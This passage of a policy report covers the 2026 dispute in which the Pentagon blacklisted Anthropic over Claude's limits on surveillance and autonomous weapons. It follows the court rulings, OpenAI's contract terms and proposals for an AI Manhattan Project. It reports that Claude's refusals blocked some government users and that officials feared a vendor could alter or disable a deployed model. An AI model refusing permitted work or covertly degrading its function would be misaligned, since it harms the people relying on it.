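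The work went ahead anyway. In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of the move, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, which gave the final deadline as September 29. On September 10, he put the figure at about 90 percent and said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. He did not explain what the percentages measured. Counting users, software tools or computing work could give quite different figures, and the last tenth may have included the hardest cases.

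A federal judge ruled against the designation in August, but MeriTalk noted that the ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The replacement was apparently finished by October. Sankar told CBS on October 11 that "it's already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact. He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building applications could choose among them. Sankar should know which models run in Palantir's software, but he is less well placed to speak for the rest of the department. He also has a product to sell, and he told the same interviewer that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial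 growth.

The ban may not have been complete, either. In May, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, was using Anthropic's new Mythos model because it was good at cyber operations. If so, the government made an exception for a capability that Anthropic's competitors could not yet match.

Michael said the transition had "been great" and that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. The contractors had said nearly the opposite in March, but both accounts could be right because the models had improved in the six months between them. Neither side published test results. Michael had a personal stake in the replacement going well because he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and the contractors were judging a change that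 had only just begun.

The Pentagon replaced its main supplier of language models on classified networks in about seven months, during a war, and replaced it in Maven sooner. It could do so because OpenAI, Google and xAI had comparable models and accepted its terms. If every developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use an open model or go without. The timetable therefore shows how hard it is to switch between frontier models, but it is very little evidence of how hard it would be to stop using them altogether.

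Maven would still work without a language model, much as it did in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but targeting would take about five times as long if the anonymous official who spoke to Manson was right.

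## What happened when Anthropic kept limits on military use

The Pentagon replaced Claude because Anthropic would not drop two restrictions. One barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The other barred using it for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. The dispute led to a presidential ban, a blacklisting under two laws, and conflicting court rulings.

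### Two limits the Pentagon had lived with

Both restrictions predated the dispute. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser rules than ordinary customers. By January 2026, the military's version of the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and even offensive cyber operations. Two bans remained, but Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

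The Pentagon had not treated the bans as a danger. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the July 2025 award came while both bans were in force.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". A few months later, Hegseth ordered similar language for all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From early December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

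### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

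Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and other agencies that needed time to replace it would have six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and went further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon to drop either the Pentagon or Anthropic, since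 it sells computing services to both.

Agencies that had no part in the dispute obeyed the order within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon followed.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the letter announcing its designation.

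### Who decides what a model may do

The Pentagon's best argument is that the officials in charge of the armed forces are accountable to voters through the president who appoints them, while Anthropic's executives are not. A ban in a contract also needs interpreting, sometimes in the middle of an operation. No commander would want a mission to depend on a call to the company, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

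Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use of Claude. The public record does not show what the executive asked.

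Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said officials feared that Anthropic might stop arguing and instead "manipulate the software" so that it no longer did what the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be grave. A language model can misread a picture or confidently state something false. A person reviewing the answer might catch the error, but an autonomous weapon would act on it. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess how the Pentagon runs operations.

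The argument about surveillance was mostly about the law. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, government agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could follow only a few people with those records, but a model could assemble files on millions. If that is legal, a contract for any lawful use permits it, so a promise to obey the law does not replace Anthropic's limit.

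Better models would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could test whether the models were good enough. But the limit on mass surveillance would matter more over time, because better models would make such surveillance easier.

The Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress should close gaps in surveillance law and that a company has no mandate to do so. This is a strong objection to a company making rules for the whole country, but a weaker one to a company deciding what it will sell, especially one that had offered to help its customer switch. Both courts that heard the case accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk.

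### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, noted that he could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but used a rarely invoked statute.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense provision enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
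| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Status in late November 2026 | Judge set the designation aside | Court upheld the designation |

Both laws define a supply chain risk with a list of hostile-sounding acts, such as sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function, followed by a broader verb. Both require officials to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires officials to warn the supplier and let it respond, though they can delay this in an urgent case.

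The powers are narrower than Hegseth's post implied. Officials can exclude a company from certain government technology purchases, including as a subcontractor. Judge Lin found nothing in section 3252 that let Hegseth order defense contractors to stop unrelated private business with Anthropic.

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713. Anthropic filed there on March 9. The same day, it sued in the federal district court in northern California over section 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

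### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial ties and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon still did not have to use Claude and could continue moving to other suppliers.

By the time she gave her final judgment on August 27, the government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael had made the claim in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the only analysis behind the designation. He warned that the Pentagon could be left with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic's technical staff testified that such interference was impossible because a deployed model does not change by itself and the company cannot reach it to alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior,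 Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain a flaw that testing would miss, but it conceded that the same was true of any company's opaque model. Its only remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

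Judge Lin concluded that the distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected other claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

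She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Three days before announcing that Claude was a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. Michael was still close to a deal the day after the formal determination. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model the National Security Agency was reportedly already using.

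She made the injunction permanent and canceled the designation under section 3252, according to Techdirt.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

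The appeals court judges were divided at the May 19 hearing. Judge Gregory Katsas said AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", so proof that the current Claude was safe did not settle much. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the supply-risk designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

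Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 law.

That conclusion depended on the meaning of two verbs in the law, which is aimed at anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation in order to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Under these definitions, neither verb requires a bad motive or secrecy. Anthropic skillfully controls Claude's design by training it to turn down certain tasks, and when Claude turns one down, the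 user does not get the function. The risk that this might happen to a military user is therefore a supply chain risk.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In response to evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, he wrote that the Pentagon will need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training, because it cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

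Katsas also relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". One known case, from 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix that problem, with no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The incident is decent evidence that refusals get in the way of government work, but poor evidence about the specialized models the Pentagon was using.

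Henderson thought the surrounding words implied a narrower meaning. She argued that a list that includes sabotage and *maliciously* introducing a function describes subversion and deceit, and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. On the majority's reading, a contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

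In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law has "an adversary", which supports the majority's view that an American company with no foreign ties can qualify. But if "manipulate" covers any skillful control for any reason, it is hard to see why Congress required malice for adding an unwanted function. Henderson's reading explains that requirement better.

Her practical worry is also hard to dismiss. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them manipulate their products as the majority understands the term. A secretary would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But in Anthropic's case, the majority accepted a "clean break" as reasonable because reviewing each contractor's uses of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

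### Speech or a contract dispute

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between them. The majority noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon never acted against it during 2024 and 2025. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The punishment came only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. Eugene Volokh quotes this reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) and notes that Henderson did not decide the free speech question.

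Judge Lin reached the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. She pointed out that the Pentagon had also tolerated the two contract limits for two years. The limits alone therefore could not explain the designation, and what had changed was that the argument had become public.

The dates cannot settle this, because Amodei rejected the term and published his criticism on the same day. The majority's best evidence is the ultimatum of February 24, when Hegseth tied the designation to a specific clause before Amodei publicly refused. Lin's best evidence is Michael's memorandum, which lists statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. She could also point to the breadth of the punishment, since a quarrel over a Pentagon contract does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

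The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain that, because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so the two rulings are less contradictory than they look. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since that law's definition is narrower.

The majority also excused the lack of advance warning, reasoning that an earlier chance to object would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19 and rejected the company's response on June 3.

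As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and to defense contractors for their other business.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

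Two commentators in Lawfare, a national security law publication, gave Anthropic reason for hope. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, found three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch, and predicted that the full court would probably hear this case. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

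### What OpenAI agreed to instead

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It announced limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that sounded like the ones the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on. It also announced a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions.

The wording explains much of the difference. The contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's own directive does not require a person to approve every attack, so this clause may forbid very little once an autonomous weapon has passed senior review. Anthropic's ban applied regardless of Pentagon policy. OpenAI did say that its contract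 refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the limit.

OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. The first version of its agreement mostly required the Pentagon to follow existing law when handling Americans' private information. The wording added on March 2, after employees and customers protested, rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that agencies buy commercially, which addresses the gap in the law that worried Amodei. But it covers only intentional surveillance, and Amodei had also warned that a model might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

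The two companies' limits therefore differ in substance on weapons and much less on surveillance. They also differ on who interprets them, because OpenAI largely adopted the government's own rules as its limits and leaves the government to interpret those rules. Sam Altman told employees at a staff meeting in early March that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

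OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards made up for the difference. It would supply its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater", though he was describing a rival that had just replaced his company. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also apply to OpenAI. If one of its filters blocked a lawful request, OpenAI would be denying the military a function of its product, just as Anthropic did.

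### The effect on other suppliers

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract. It told Judge Lin that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The 2025 contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times that, and about a tenth of the $19 billion in yearly revenue Anthropic projected in March.

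The company made this estimate for a lawsuit and assumed the harshest version of the ban, which Lin's injunction blocked within a month. The government cited news of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as proof that the company had suffered little. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting Anthropic at the time. The actual losses are not public, but early on, over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

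The lesson for other suppliers is that refusing a Pentagon demand can endanger their commercial business, which is nearly all of a frontier developer's business. A company could accept losing a contract worth one percent of its revenue much more easily than it could ignore a threat to its largest customers.

Contractors that used Claude had to work out what the ban covered. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told offices to write the prohibition into "all current and future contracts". Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on what to do if they had already used Claude to help produce something they were selling. For example, a contractor whose programmers had used Claude to write part of a logistics system could not easily tell whether it had to rewrite that part. The rule was clearer after the D.C. Circuit's April order. MeriTalk reported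 that contractors could not use Claude on defense contracts but could keep using it for other work.

The September ruling has made suppliers more nervous about their own terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, advised government contractors to pay close attention to the broad definition of a supply chain risk. Its president, Matt Schruers, had warned in April of "substantial business uncertainty", according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Anthropic similarly argued in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

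No other frontier developer is publicly known to have refused a Pentagon deal over such limits since then. The eight companies that signed in May accepted "lawful operational use". OpenAI says it rejected a clause calling for minimal refusals, a smaller step than refusing a deal, and it did not lose the contract. Other companies may have negotiated limits that remain secret.

Fear of being punished like Anthropic cannot explain all of this, because Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" terms for the unclassified portal before Hegseth punished anyone. Fear more plausibly explains later decisions, such as Google's classified deal in April, but Google also had to keep up with competitors and wanted to expand its military business. Trump has since made part of the Pentagon's position policy for every supplier. His June memorandum requires vendors to get the government's approval before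 disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

### Whether the same law could reach a slowdown

Anthropic's dispute was about limits on how its models could be used, not how fast it developed them. There is no public case of the US government punishing a frontier developer for slowing its research or delaying its next model.

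The supply chain laws would be awkward to use against a developer that stops training new models. Its existing models would keep working as before, so it would not obviously be manipulating anything. Excluding its products would also deprive the Pentagon of models it already had without producing a better one. The Defense Production Act looks more suitable, but using it to force researchers to invent a more capable model would go much further than Hegseth's threat to use it to get Claude without restrictions.

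The D.C. Circuit majority assumed that the Pentagon will always need newer models. A future government could cite that need against a supplier that stopped making them, though nobody made that argument in this case. The government has also used its power to restrict existing models. Constantin mentions that in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend two, which cut off developers in India overnight.

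## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Some people in Washington and the AI industry want the government to speed up the development of more capable models through a crash program like the one that produced the atomic bomb. The 2025 contracts hardly affect the pace of development, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about what a finished model may do. People use the name "Manhattan Project" for quite different plans, and the one the government has launched is the least like the original.

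### What the original project was

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942. The project's one goal was to build a usable atomic bomb. The government owned the plants and their output, even where companies ran the plants. Secrecy was so extreme that Harry Truman, who was vice president for almost three months, got a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output in its most expensive year, or about $122 billion at today's output. It puts the peak for the Apollo moon program at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion a year today.

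The bomb project could spend that much usefully because physicists already knew roughly what to build. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that a crash program can greatly shorten the work only after a field has reached this point. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. They also warn that governments' interest in openness and cooperation may change suddenly once they think a clear route to AGI exists. AI companies have a route of a kind, since training with more computing power has reliably produced better models, but nobody knows how much AGI would take.

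### Aschenbrenner's merged project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In the fourth part, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

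Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government, in which the companies could stay privately owned. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He concedes that this much private involvement would be unusual for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may own a complete nuclear weapon. Companies could later sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

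Aschenbrenner's main reason is security. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file can run the model. He thinks no private company could keep the weights from Chinese intelligence without extensive government help. He also thinks elected governments, not chief executives, should control something this powerful.

He also argues for the project on safety grounds. Competing companies may all be afraid to stop and fix a problem, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. In his example, officials are deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of worrying test results, but they have also just learned that China has stolen the weights.

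Aschenbrenner says he is mostly predicting the project rather than recommending it, but his essay also calls it "the only sane" option. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the prediction is not neutral, because describing AI as a contest for national survival makes that contest more likely. This objection applies the securitization theorists' argument to a single essay. The effect is hard to test, and US officials had other reasons to worry about China in 2024.

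*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet, none of which became a secret government project. A commenter replied that those industries had no single stage that was both very difficult and easy to monitor. Uranium enrichment is such a stage for nuclear weapons, and training on huge clusters might be one for AI. The reply is a good one, but it shows only that a government could take control of AI development.

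### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar idea the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot carry out its own proposals. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations as a whole.

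The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund those contracts. It also recommended that Congress direct the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest in a system that lets the government move its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. If a factory has a DX order for transformers and an ordinary order from a power company, it must fill the DX order first.

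The recommendation sets no budget or deadline and does not propose merging companies or imposing secrecy. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed it, said the program would have to work through contracts and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch", according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo also relied on contracts with industry. However, the government owned what those contractors built, while companies could keep the models under the commission's plan as written.

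Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the United States had the capability than China. The comparison with China does not answer the question, because it matters much less which government paid for the system if nobody can control it.

Critics said the commission had very little evidence that China was racing to AGI. They have a strong case, since none of the commission's six hearings in 2024 was specifically about AGI, though one covered emerging technologies. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's claim that the two countries are "neck and neck", but the claim is about important new technologies in general, and which country is ahead varies by technology.

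Kuiken's own argument does not depend on such evidence, since he told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. Some caution is reasonable because those agencies do miss things, but the same assumption would justify a crash program whatever the evidence showed, including the estimates that put Chinese models about seven months behind. At least one commissioner also had a professional interest in the subject. Reuters described Jacob Helberg as a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

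### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

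The order is mostly about using AI for science. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, must build a shared platform that combines its supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The agents are supposed to suggest hypotheses and help test them. A materials scientist looking for a new alloy might have the platform simulate thousands of candidates and send the best few to a robot to make. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them.

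The order describes models for particular sciences. It does not instruct anyone to build AGI, although Trump writes in it of a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Much of the work is "subject to available appropriations", because a president cannot create a budget by executive order.

The mission has grown quickly since then. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and the Department of Energy had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead only 19, but 157 companies take part (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*). The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply.

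A second round in October added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million. Examples in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulated fusion reactor, a bigger database of RNA structures and better maps of underground heat. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's new name for all AI and does not refer to systems far beyond human ability.

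The companies are paying for part of this themselves. In October 2026, 11 of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits for computing time, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, the rival chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Google and Anthropic are also contributing. Anthropic's contribution came weeks after an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon systems.

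OpenAI has promised credits worth a hundred times the $2 million that public records show the Pentagon had committed under its 2025 agreement with the company. Credits cost a company less than their list price, so the comparison overstates OpenAI's contribution. Still, the Manhattan Project paid companies to build something they would never have built alone, while here the companies are giving the government access to products they already sell.

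It is also unclear how much of the public money is new. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has rejected reports that his office is taking funds from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within ten years, which would be a great achievement but is very hard to measure.

### How the plans compare with the original

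The table scores each plan against four features of the Manhattan Project.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's project | Commission's program | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Yes | Partly, through a joint venture | No, contracts with companies | Partly, public platform with private models |
| Secrecy | Yes | Yes, but Congress would know | Not specified | Mostly open |
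| One goal | Yes, a bomb | Yes, superintelligence | Yes, AGI | No, at least 20 scientific challenges |
| Yearly cost as a share of US output | 0.4% at its peak | Over 1%, if it spent $1 trillion in three years | Not specified | Under 0.02% |

The last figure assumes that agencies spend the whole $5 billion in one year. Even then, the mission's spending as a share of the economy would be about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

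By late 2026, some parts of a national project exist, but not as one program. The government has a scientific AI platform and agreements with most of the leading developers, and commercial models run on classified networks. There is no merged laboratory or secure site for the country's best AI researchers, and no public sign that Congress has funded a race to AGI or that AI equipment has a DX rating. Aschenbrenner expected his project to be underway between late 2026 and 2028, so he could still be right.

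### How large a project could get

Berg and Ho tried to work out what a full national project would achieve. They imagined that the government started it, pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent as large a share of output as Manhattan or Apollo. They did not recommend this or predict that it would happen. Their first calculation, which uses Apollo's share, goes roughly like this:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware.
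2. Chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so the three years together buy what about $780 billion would have bought at the start.
3. Each dollar buys 22 billion arithmetic operations per second, or 44 billion if the chips use less precise numbers.
4. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.
5. The result is a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

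The Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. That is still nearly 3,000 times the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

The second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend and a national project got most of the AI chips in the United States, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip of the time. From this, Berg and Ho get about 3 × 10²⁹ operations for a training run. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model trained by mid-2025. An earlier Epoch report had asked whether developers could do training runs of similar size by 2030, so a national project might get there about two years sooner.

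A lack of electricity would probably not stop a Manhattan Project for AI. Its chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. But power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

Two years of extra computing power would not necessarily bring two years of progress. Berg and Ho note that developers have to run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and more chips do not eliminate all of that delay. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would be an obvious reason to start a national project, but it would also cut off much of the project's hardware supply.

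### What public money would still add

Relative to the economy, private companies are already spending more than the government did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned roughly $650 billion of capital investment for the year, much of it for data centers. That is about 2 percent of US output, five times the Manhattan Project's peak share and more than twice Apollo's. Some of the money goes to warehouses, foreign sites and ordinary cloud services, but even if only a fifth paid for developing frontier models, that would exceed $122 billion.

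Another $122 billion of public money would raise the total by just under a fifth. Factories can make a limited number of advanced chips in a year, so part of the extra money would only push up prices.

Pooling would make more difference. The second calculation uses only chips that companies were expected to buy anyway, so its whole gain comes from putting them in one project. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so the gain equals a little over one year of growth. A government could get much of the speedup with hardly any new spending by forcing or persuading companies to merge.

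The DX rating determines who gets equipment first but does not increase the supply. If every AI company's orders had the rating, none would gain an advantage over the others, and other buyers, such as hospitals that need transformers, would wait longer. The rating also has no legal force over factories in Taiwan.

Public money would matter more if private investment collapsed. Investors could lose patience with AI companies long before AGI arrived, and multiyear federal contracts could let the companies that held them keep their data centers running through a slump that would otherwise slow the whole industry. This may be the most important way the commission's proposal would affect the pace of AI development, though the commission did not present the contracts that way.

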